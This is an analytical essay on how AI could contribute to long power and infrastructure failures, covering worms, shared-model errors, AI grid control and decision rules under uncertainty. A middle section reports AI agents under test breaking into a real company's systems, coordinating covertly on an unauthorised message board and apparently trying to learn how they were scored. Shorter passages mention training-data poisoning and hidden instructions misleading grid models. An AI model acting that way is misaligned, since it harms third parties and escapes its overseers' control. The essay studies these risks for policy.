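*Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, estimates the cost of a similar attack, in which hackers black out 15 north-eastern US states and Washington DC. According to Insurance Journal's summary, 93 million people lose power and the US economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

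| | GovAI (2026) | Lloyd's, standard case | Lloyd's, most extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without power | About 100 million | 93 million | At least 93 million |
| Economic loss | $100 billion | $243 billion | More than $1 trillion |
| Loss per person affected | About $1,000 | About $2,600 | Up to about $11,000 |
| Insurance claims | Not part of the estimate | $21.4 billion | $71.1 billion |

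The two studies differ less than their loss figures do. In the Lloyd's scenario, some areas regain power within a day while others wait for weeks. The Lloyd's total includes damaged equipment, lost sales by electricity suppliers and other businesses, and disruption to supply chains. It covers losses over five years, according to *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*, a news report from the time. A supplier that goes bankrupt two years after the blackout would raise the Lloyd's figure, but would not affect a count of production lost during the week of the blackout. Inflation since 2015 makes the gap between the figures slightly wider.

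The larger difference is that Lloyd's assumes the attack succeeds and estimates its cost, which is what an insurer needs to know, whereas GovAI examines whether anyone could carry it out. In the Lloyd's scenario, the attackers target power generators and disable 100 of them in the extreme case. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that only 10% of the targeted generators have to fail. The attackers must therefore reach ten times as many generators as they disable, which takes the same coordination that GovAI regards as the main obstacle.

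Insurance would cover about 9% of the standard loss and 7% of the extreme one. Households, governments and uninsured companies would bear the rest.

### One flaw in many systems

Shared software can remove much of the need for coordination. Suppose an attacker must disable 20 particular sites and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the sites all use different systems, the chance of disabling all 20 is about one in a million. If they all run the same unpatched software and one flaw gives access to every site, the chance is one in two.

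NotPetya, released in June 2017, was an attack of this kind. It was a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it spread through Windows computers whose owners had not updated them. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the worm halted Maersk, a company with about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, for a week. Nobody had to plan a separate attack on Maersk. Recovery also depended on luck. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the worm had destroyed every connected copy of the directory that Maersk's network needed to function, but one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline.

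*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), estimates that NotPetya cost about $10 billion and that WannaCry, another worm from the same year, cost about $1 billion. An accidental off switch in WannaCry stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that, with modest changes, either worm could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

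Unlike in the grid attack, they find a narrow bottleneck here. The hardest step is developing what they call an "elite exploit", a way of using a flaw in widely used software that needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this quality that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. Once these were public, other people used them to build both WannaCry and NotPetya within two months.

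This makes worms more convenient for setting a capability threshold, because a developer can test an AI system for one specific ability. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents were asked to assume that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards. Under these assumptions, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In a separate calculation covering only the first major worm, the increase was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

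Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about the abilities of mid-level attackers and the willingness of states. Halstead and Righetti advise treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and its median expert expected AI to reach the bar in 2031, a date Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative. When they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, so they do not think AI has met the bar, but they find it hard to rule out that such a release would meet it.

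Halstead had been less worried a year earlier. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (2025), he said his team leaned towards the "cyber-chill" view, partly because most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and even the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya was not world-changing. This is a fair reading of past attacks, but their average cost is a poor guide to future losses.

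A worm that costs $100 billion may also be a different kind of disaster from a blackout that costs the same. NotPetya mostly damaged computers and data. Whether a worm would also cut off power or water depends on how well utilities separate their office computers from the systems that run their equipment.

Shared software can also fail without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and banks stopped processing transactions, at a total cost of more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, one at a time. Engineers knew what the fault was and how to fix it, and they had electricity. They would have much less to work with if a shared failure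 also cut off power or telephones.

An AI model that many organisations use could cause a similar failure, and three companies already supply the models behind most AI agents. The failure might be harder to spot than a crashed computer, because a faulty model could go on giving plausible but wrong advice.

### Accidents when AI runs the equipment

Grid operators already use AI to predict demand. *AI for the Grid* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that operators use forecasts made a few hours ahead to match supply with demand, and forecasts made days ahead to decide how much reserve capacity to schedule. A forecast that underestimates demand on a very hot or cold day could leave too few power plants ready to run.

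If many utilities use the same AI model, their forecasting errors can coincide and leave a region short of power, even when the model is accurate for each utility. In an invented example, ten utilities each forecast the next day's demand, and each is typically wrong by 500 MW. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out and the regional total is typically wrong by about 1,600 MW. If all ten use the same AI model and always err in the same direction as each other, the typical regional error is 5,000 MW. With 3,000 MW of spare capacity and normally distributed errors, the region would run short on about 3% of days in the first case and 27% in the second. No utility would notice the difference from its own record, because its forecasts would be equally accurate in both cases.

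A shortage like this would usually cause rolling power cuts that last for hours. A longer failure becomes more likely when AI errors damage equipment. A US Energy Department study, reported by Utility Dive, describes an attacker tampering with a model's training data so that a system meant to detect wear in oil and gas equipment never recommends maintenance. A model could also miss a rare defect by accident if its training data contained few examples of it. If many utilities relied on that model, transformers of the same type could wear out unnoticed across the country and then fail during the same heatwave. Utilities would then all need replacements at once, and these take more than two years to arrive.

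The risk is greater when the AI system can act as well as advise. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) lists real-time grid control among the uses of AI in the energy sector. It warns that small, carefully chosen changes to a model's measurements can alter its predictions while looking like normal data, and that misleading instructions hidden in the text a model reads could lead to unsafe actions. Even without an attack, a broken sensor can feed a model bad measurements. Human supervision is of limited help when a failure spreads within seconds. In the Iberian blackout, the second group of generators disconnected 19 seconds after the first, which is too little time for an operator to question a recommendation.

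If an AI controller cannot override the grid's automatic protective devices, many of its mistakes should cause a power cut without damaging equipment. Restarting the grid could still be difficult. A model trained on data from normal grid operation has few examples of a black start (restarting a grid without outside power), so its advice might be least reliable during the restart, when operators most need it.

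No inquiry into the 2003, 2021 or 2025 failures described earlier blamed an AI system. The argument that AI could cause a long failure is therefore based on known weaknesses in the technology and on how quickly operators adopt it, with no past disaster to show how long such a failure would last.

### What AI agents have done in tests and in real networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture, and another imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. In results that AISI published in March 2026, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the company network, while the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven on the industrial one. A month later, Claude Mythos Preview captured the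 whole company network in three of ten attempts but did not complete the industrial range. More capable systems have appeared since, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current AI can do.

The ranges had no defenders trying to stop the agents, so the results are a poor guide to how agents would perform against well-protected utilities. Each test also covered only one network. An agent that takes over one simulated plant has shown some of the skills in GovAI's scenario, but not the ability to use them against a hundred different plants in the same week.

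An incident in July 2026 is more relevant to coordination. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, calls the agents "rogue OpenAI agents". METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

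In this incident, hundreds of agents coordinated with no human directing them. If the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack is organising many different tasks at once, groups of AI agents might weaken that obstacle faster than GovAI's comparison with past cyberattacks would suggest. Threatening to retaliate against a country also would not deter agents that no government sent. But the agents all targeted one software company, so they did not have to learn the engineering of different power plants, and they damaged no physical equipment. The incident is therefore much weaker evidence about what agents could do to a grid than about how well they can organise.

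In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens industrial controllers, small computers that run machinery such as pumps and production lines (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers' main targets include the energy, water, chemical and food sectors. The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools, and that this is "not a theoretical risk".

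The advisory lists equipment damage, safety incidents and cascading effects as possible, but does not report that any occurred. The agencies assess that the attackers were probably studying their targets and developing their tools to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise distinguishes the activity from confirmed destructive attacks. The controllers most at risk were those that owners had left exposed to the internet or poorly protected. Large utilities with stronger defences would be harder targets.

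An attack on French supermarkets two months later did cause physical damage. In the early hours of 12 October, attackers took control of refrigeration systems and raised temperatures to 50°C for about six hours. The attack affected about 700 supermarkets according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026), and at least 350 according to iefimerida's *Γαλλία*, a Greek news report. The Intermarché chain reported losing tens of millions of euros in a day.

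Nobody has established that the attackers used AI, and they may not have needed it. In Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*, security engineer Kevin Tellier says that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". The systems ran software from a few manufacturers, some of it so old that it no longer received updates. iefimerida reports that in August a security company had published details of flaws in one of the controllers. The attackers made no ransom demand, and no group claimed responsibility.

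The attack shows how attackers can use shared equipment to get around the coordination problem. Someone reached hundreds of sites in one night, enough to meet GovAI's requirement of dozens to hundreds of targets. But refrigerators are far simpler than substations, and the shops were restocking two days later because farms, factories and lorries still worked. A food shortage would have lasted much longer if the attack had stopped those too.

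### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures at Microsoft, the US air traffic control network, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the NSA led many people to suspect a single cause. Social media posts had predicted a global cyberattack for 17 November. Officials denied an attack, and each organisation gave a different explanation for its failure.

Microsoft's outage was a cascading failure, much like one on a power grid. Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026), a Vietnamese report, gives the company's explanation. A software update from July had left a hidden fault in the servers that direct traffic to its email and office services. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved traffic from Teams onto the same servers, which were already short of about 14% of their capacity. When some servers failed, an automatic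 system sent their users to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that the outage lasted nearly a day and that Microsoft found no evidence that a cyberattack or AI was involved.

The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the US after communications became unstable at 17 of its 22 main control centres (Hanson 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, traced the problem to a technician in Arkansas who was installing a new network device without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation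 led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). The technician forced the installation through, and the resulting flood of messages spread over a backup copper line to the rest of the network.

Responsibility is still in dispute. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that L3Harris, the contractor, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the supplier of the device says it worked as configured. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. All the aircraft already in the air landed safely, and the US transportation secretary said the agency's own AI tool played no part. Bedford's preliminary findings support an ordinary installation error better than an attack.

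In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the technology executive T.J. Marlin calls it "statistically improbable" that so many failures coincided by chance, and suspects a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. How improbable it is depends on how often large outages normally happen. If outages are independent and the US averages one a week, six or more in a week should happen about once in 32 years. If it averages two a week, that should happen about once in 14 months. People are also more likely to notice and report outages after the first few have made the news. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, in the same report, considers a common cause very unlikely but does not rule it out.

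Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin made the strongest official claim about AI, saying it had likely caused a recent series of outages. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he was repeating an unnamed technology industry contact's claim that AI writes and repairs code faster than older systems can handle. He offered no evidence from any of the outages, and Microsoft's explanation of at least one contradicts his.

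A more modest theory is that fixing the software flaws AI finds could itself cause failures. Senator Mark Warner, a senior member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues that AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations have to fix many at once, which strains systems never built for such rapid change. The NSA outage is the best candidate for an example of this. *Strah pred tehnološkim mrkom*, a Slovenian report that relays CNN, says that staff lost access to a classified internal network for two days, and that US officials linked the problem to updates for flaws in a widely used programming language. Private researchers had found those flaws the previous month using AI tools. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

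If the officials are right, AI contributed to that outage without attacking or controlling anything. The same pressure could cause correlated failures, because organisations that use the same software would all rush to install the same update. Waiting to test it first is also risky. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google warned that week that attackers were using AI to work out from software updates which flaws they repair, and then attacking anyone who has not yet installed them. A utility that takes a month to test an update is exposed for that month, but it could cause its own blackout by installing the update overnight.

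## How to choose when probabilities cannot be trusted

A utility that can either install an untested update tonight or stay exposed for a month has to choose without reliable odds that either option will end in disaster. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes gave other examples of such uncertainty, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He saw no scientific basis for giving these a probability: "We simply do not know." Weisbach notes in *Legal Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that people in 1937 still had to make decisions that depended on such events.

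The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses Keynes's passage in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an article about regulators who can list a technology's possible effects but not their probabilities. Keynes thought that people cope by assuming the future will resemble the present, trusting market prices or copying everyone else, and he considered all three habits unreliable. Sunstein's example of the first is concluding that AI will not cause horrific harm because new technologies have not done so thus far. Economists and statisticians have proposed more formal rules, which can give opposite answers to the same problem.

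### One decision under three rules

Suppose a grid operator must decide whether to let an AI system control grid equipment or only give advice. The invented scores below measure how good each result would be for the region, so −200 is ten times as bad as −20.

| | All goes well | The AI system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | +10 | −200 |
| Restrict | +4 | −20 |

Restriction still loses 20 points in a failure because staff follow some of the bad advice.

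An operator who uses expected value needs the probability of failure, p:

Connect = 10(1 − p) − 200p = 10 − 210p

Restrict = 4(1 − p) − 20p = 4 − 24p

The two are equal when the probability of failure, p, is 6/186, or about 3.2%. The operator should connect the system if p is lower and restrict it if p is higher.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for cases without known probabilities. The worst outcome is −200 for connecting and −20 for restricting, so under maximin the operator restricts.

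Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, defines regret as the gap between a result and the best one available in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An operator who restricts the system can miss out on at most 6 points, if all goes well, while one who connects it can lose an extra 180 if it fails. This rule therefore also favours restriction.

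Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses p, the probability of failure, so an operator who follows either rule would restrict the system even if p were one in a billion.

### When experts can agree only on a range

The operator's advisers might agree only that the chance of failure is between 1% and 10%. At 1%, connecting scores 7.9 and restricting about 3.8. At 10%, connecting scores −11 and restricting 1.6. The operator could decide to act only when one option is at least as good as the other at every probability in the range, a standard that *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls "objectively rational". Under this standard, a range of 5% to 20% would favour restricting, but 1% to 10% favours neither option because it includes the break-even point of 3.2%. The main objection is that the standard often gives no answer when experts disagree, which is when people most need one.

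Using a range of estimates works well when every value in the range supports the same choice. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should go ahead even without knowing the exact benefits.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) provides a rule that always gives an answer. The operator calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. With a range of 1% to 10%, the lowest expected values are −11 for connecting and 1.6 for restricting, so the operator restricts. With a range of 1% to 3%, they are 3.7 and about 3.3, so the operator connects. The rule is the same as ordinary expected value when the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin when it contains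 every probability from 0 to 100%.

The starting point is an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People who can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball tend to prefer urn A, whichever colour they have to bet on. Explaining this preference takes a set of probabilities, because with a single probability, black and red would both need a less than even chance in urn B, which is impossible. If urn B might hold anything from 40 to 60 black balls, its lowest expected win is $40 on either colour, compared with $50 from urn A.

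The main objection to the rule concerns what happens when people learn something new. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such preferences can lead people to reject free information or to let money already spent affect later choices. Their example is an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in an unknown mixture. Suppose someone can bet $10 on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". The first bet has an expected win of $6.67, because 80 balls are red or yellow. The second might be worth only $3.33, because there may be no yellow balls. The person therefore chooses "red or yellow".

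Now someone offers to tell the person, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the person must choose between red and black, and switches to black because there may be no red balls. Anyone who expects to switch effectively holds the "black or yellow" bet from the start, and would pay up to $3.33 not to be told.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unclear. That may be a good defence of a gambler's preferences, but it is a weaker defence of a safety regulator's, because a regulator should not have a reason to avoid a free test result.

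### Objections to ignoring probability

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is interesting, well paid and in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the bad job, however safe the flight and however much better the Chicago job. The same rule would forbid crossing a street. Harsanyi objects that it is irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on a possible disaster, however unlikely. He adds that maximin gives reasonable advice only when expected utility, the average of how good the outcomes are for the chooser, gives much the same advice.

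This objection is decisive against using maximin for everyday decisions, because people know roughly how often, for example, planes crash. It is less decisive for new technologies, which have no such record. Harsanyi would not accept the distinction because, as a Bayesian, he holds that a rational person can always assign some probability, even if it is only a personal judgement.

A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options comes out best. Suppose a salesperson offers the grid operator a third option, handing the whole grid to an untested AI system. This scores +300 if all goes well and −1,000 if the system fails. If all goes well, connecting falls 290 points short of the new best result and restricting falls 296 short. The largest regrets become 290 for connecting, 296 for restricting and 980 for the new option.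 The operator rejects the new option but switches from restricting to connecting, although nothing about either has changed. A public body would struggle to justify reversing its decision because of a reckless offer that it rejected, though a defender of the rule could say that people do regret missed opportunities.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951. The chooser picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option by its best and worst outcomes:

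Score = α × best + (1 − α) × worst

When α is 0, this rule is maximin. In the grid example, the operator restricts the system unless α is above about 96.8%, which leaves a weight of 3.2% on the worst outcome. This equals the break-even probability because, with only two outcomes, the weight is used in the calculation just as a probability would be.

With more outcomes, the score ignores everything between the best and the worst. A plan that yields +10 in 99 of 100 possible futures and −20 in the other gets the same score as a plan that yields −20 in 99 and +10 in one. The weight also has no basis in evidence, so two officials with the same information can reach opposite decisions only because one is more optimistic.

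### What a missing state does to the answer

The grid table leaves out at least one way that restricting an AI system could go wrong. A cyberattack could spread through the grid too fast for human defenders to contain, when an AI system with control of the equipment could have contained it.

| | All goes well | The AI system fails | Defenders are too slow without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | +10 | −200 | +5 |
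| Restrict | +4 | −20 | −250 |

The worst outcome is now −250 for restricting and −200 for connecting, so maximin favours connecting. The largest regret is 255 for restricting and still 180 for connecting, so minimax regret favours connecting too. Here is how the rules compare:

| Rule | Choice with two states | Choice with three states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Restrict if failure is likelier than 3.2% | Restrict if failure is likelier than 3.2% plus about 1.3 times the chance of the third state |
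| Lowest expected value, with failure at 1% to 10% | Restrict | Restrict, unless the chance of the third state could be above about 5% |
| Hurwicz's weighting | Restrict, unless α is above 96.8% | Connect at any weight |
| Maximin | Restrict | Connect |
| Minimax regret | Restrict | Connect |

If the third state has a one-in-a-million chance, it hardly affects expected value, but it reverses the decision under maximin and minimax regret. Both rules still depend on a judgement about probability, because someone has to decide which states are credible enough to list, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by adding a state in which the alternative leads to a bad enough disaster.

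Treating all the listed states as equally likely does not solve the problem, because the longer list again reverses the answer. With two states at 50% each, restriction scores −8 and connection −95. With three states at a third each, restriction scores about −89 and connection about −62.

Harsanyi's example also depends on leaving out a possible state. He assumes that the New Yorker could die soon only in a plane crash. If a car might kill the person in New York, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin no longer favours either.

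The third state in the grid example has real counterparts in debates about AI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that powerful AI in the right hands could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Sunstein warns that removing one worst case can create new and uncertain risks. A fair list of disasters would therefore include those that precautions might cause or fail to prevent, judged by the same test of credibility as those that AI might cause.

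### Looking for an option that holds up

Analysts who use robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed for long-term planning, put less effort into ranking the existing options and more into improving them. They use a computer model to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They find the conditions in which the plan does badly, change it to cope with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

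Suppose the grid operator decides that any result below −50 is unacceptable. Connecting breaks that limit when the AI system fails, and restricting breaks it when defenders are too slow. The analysts might design a third plan in which the AI system gives advice on ordinary days, staff can hand it limited control during an attack, and crews keep practising manual operation. If that plan scored +6, −40 and −30 in the three states, it would never break the limit, and it would rank first under both maximin and minimax regret. If the third state is very unlikely, connecting would still have the highest expected value as long as the probability of failure was below about 2.4%.

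The main objection to this method is that its results depend on which futures the analysts simulate and what they count as acceptable. A plan that works in 95% of the simulated futures may not have a 95% chance of working, because the other 5% could include the most probable futures. The model also cannot reveal a failure that nobody has built into it. Even so, the method makes people look for better plans, which a table with two fixed options does not.

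### Sunstein's case for maximin

Sunstein argues that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, can be reasonable under Knightian uncertainty, when the probabilities are unknown. He starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could face almost unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example that meets all three. Option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

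Real decisions rarely meet the condition about gains. People hardly need a theory to justify a precaution that requires them to give up almost nothing, but they do care when they must give up a lot. Sunstein therefore relaxes the condition and compares how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's with how much people would give up by avoiding that option. In one of his examples, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following strict maximin would ban it, but Sunstein suggests that if the possible loss matters little, the regulator could accept it for the much larger possible gain.

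This comparison uses the sizes of the outcomes instead of their probabilities, but the resulting choice still implies a judgment about probability. In the two-state grid example, restriction gives up 6 points to avoid an extra loss of 180. Anyone who prefers restriction on those terms is acting as though the chance of failure were above 3.2%. The comparison still helps, because judging whether failure could plausibly be above 3.2% is easier than estimating its exact probability.

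Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this does not mean the dogs have good grounds for them. Critics often complain that maximin requires unlimited fear of risk. The same reply applies, because their complaint depends on the chooser knowing that the disaster is unlikely, which a person under Knightian uncertainty does not know.

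Sunstein concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often put the chance of catastrophe within a range, such as between 1% and 5%. They then have better tools than strict maximin, including Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

He also shows how maximin could ruin a society that faces many dangers. Suppose a country faces 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other serious harms that have up to a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on preventing the first catastrophe, it has nothing left for the others or for the harms it can confidently expect.

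Sunstein sees no sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%. But eliminating every worst case would mean giving up very large gains in wealth, health and safety. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that some of them may prove unnecessary. He also sees reason for caution about maximin, because earlier writers used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as leading examples for it, and he thinks both now look badly out of date.

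### A stronger claim about AI regulation

Tokson (2024) goes further in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, and calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that justifies a maximin approach. The computer scientists behind the AI Snake Oil newsletter had argued that governments should not restrict people on the basis of unquantifiable AI risks. Tokson replies that governments have long acted on dangers they could not measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change, and that they could act too late if they waited for exact figures.

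Tokson also argues that experts' estimates have some basis. An AI catastrophe would involve several steps, such as the development of highly capable AI and a failure to align it with human goals, and each has partial precedents. Existing systems pursue goals their designers did not intend. In one of his examples, an AI system that was supposed to sort data deleted it all instead. Experts can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. This is a good reply to the claim that history offers no guidance, but the precedents are little help in judging how large each probability should be.

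The argument also makes maximin less necessary. Tokson cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. He is probably referring to the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, where the share was 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording. If a regulator can trust a figure near 10%, expected value supports strong precautions, just as it supports restriction in the two-state grid example. If the regulator cannot trust it, the figure does not show that the danger passes the "nontrivial" threshold Tokson sets for using maximin. The strongest part of his case is that a lack of precise probabilities does not justify doing nothing, and this point depends on neither the survey nor maximin.

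Sceptics of early regulation object that rules cannot reliably target harms nobody has foreseen. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new AI applications, and that rules should be specific to each use. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks (the dangers it adds to those of older technology). Both positions rely on people being able to learn from early harms and correct their mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives incorrect refunds, but much less so for a failure that destroys a region's power transformers.

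### Why irreversible choices cost more

The grid operator may not have to decide today. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by the economist Claude Henry the same year showed that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage because it ends the chance to learn before deciding. Both concerned natural environments. A government can preserve a forest this year and still clear it next year, but it cannot bring the original forest back after clearing it.

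Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the result with two periods. Someone decides whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it alone, and learns at the start of the second period what each choice would then be worth. The extra value of keeping the choice open is:

Option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

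E is the expected value. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second is the average result for someone who picks whichever option looks better on average, without learning the facts. The difference is never negative, because the person who learns the facts can always make the same choice as the person who doesn't.

In the two-state grid example, suppose the system has a 2% chance of failing, and connecting it is irreversible because the operator scraps the manual controls and the staff who knew how to use them leave. A year of testing would reveal whether the system will fail.

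Connect now = 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−200) = 5.8

Test, then choose = 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4

The option value is 3.6 points. At a 2% chance of failure, connecting is better than restricting forever, but the operator should still wait if a year's delay loses less than that. Fisher stresses that this does not depend on disliking risk, so it applies even to someone who cares only about averages. A financial option is valuable for the same reason, because its owner can see what happens to the price before deciding whether to buy.

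Waiting has this value only if people learn something from it, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out. If the grid test caught only half of the fatal faults, the option value would fall to 1.8 points. Learning is especially difficult for left-tail risks. A year of normal operation would probably reveal a fault that appears every week, but not one that appears only in a once-in-thirty-years freeze. To find the second fault, the operator would have to simulate the freeze or inspect the system's design.

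Option value may also matter less than other considerations. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

The original result applies most clearly to all-or-nothing decisions. If the operator can choose how much of the grid to connect, uncertainty about the future does not always justify connecting less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

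### When waiting is irreversible too

Delay can also close off choices. The OECD gives the example of climate policy. A government that cuts emissions may spend money it cannot recover, but waiting allows warming that it cannot reverse. Both options are partly irreversible, so the principle alone does not favour either.

The third state creates the same problem for the grid operator. If a fast attack comes during the year of testing, the operator ends up 255 points worse off than if it had connected the AI system. If the chance of such an attack is above about 1.4%, the expected loss from waiting exceeds the test's value of 3.6 points. Below that, it is better to test first unless delay causes other large losses.

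Winter and Bullock use option value to argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it later. Detailed rules are hard to undo once companies and agencies have organised themselves around them, so a strict law passed too early could also be a lasting mistake. Delay in building capacity is close to irreversible too, because hiring experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers takes years, and a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion.

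Winter and Bullock's approach works best if there is some warning before a disaster. They accept that preparation might stop being enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were already appearing. If the first clear sign of danger were a failure that destroyed equipment across several countries, a well-staffed agency could help with recovery but would be too late to prevent the loss.

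The operator can also make connecting an AI system easier to reverse by keeping the manual controls and training staff to use them. It can then disconnect a faulty system and return to manual operation. This preserves the chance to learn from faults that first appear as warnings or small errors, but not from a fault whose first visible sign is a destroyed transformer.

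## The argument for precaution and its objections

A grid operator that keeps its manual controls is paying for protection it may never need. Most arguments for precautions against AI disasters have the same structure, with four premises:

1. A loss that people cannot readily reverse is possible.
2. Its probability is not negligible, or nobody knows that it is.
3. The proposed measure would make the loss less likely or less severe.
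4. The measure costs less than the protection is worth and creates no comparable danger.

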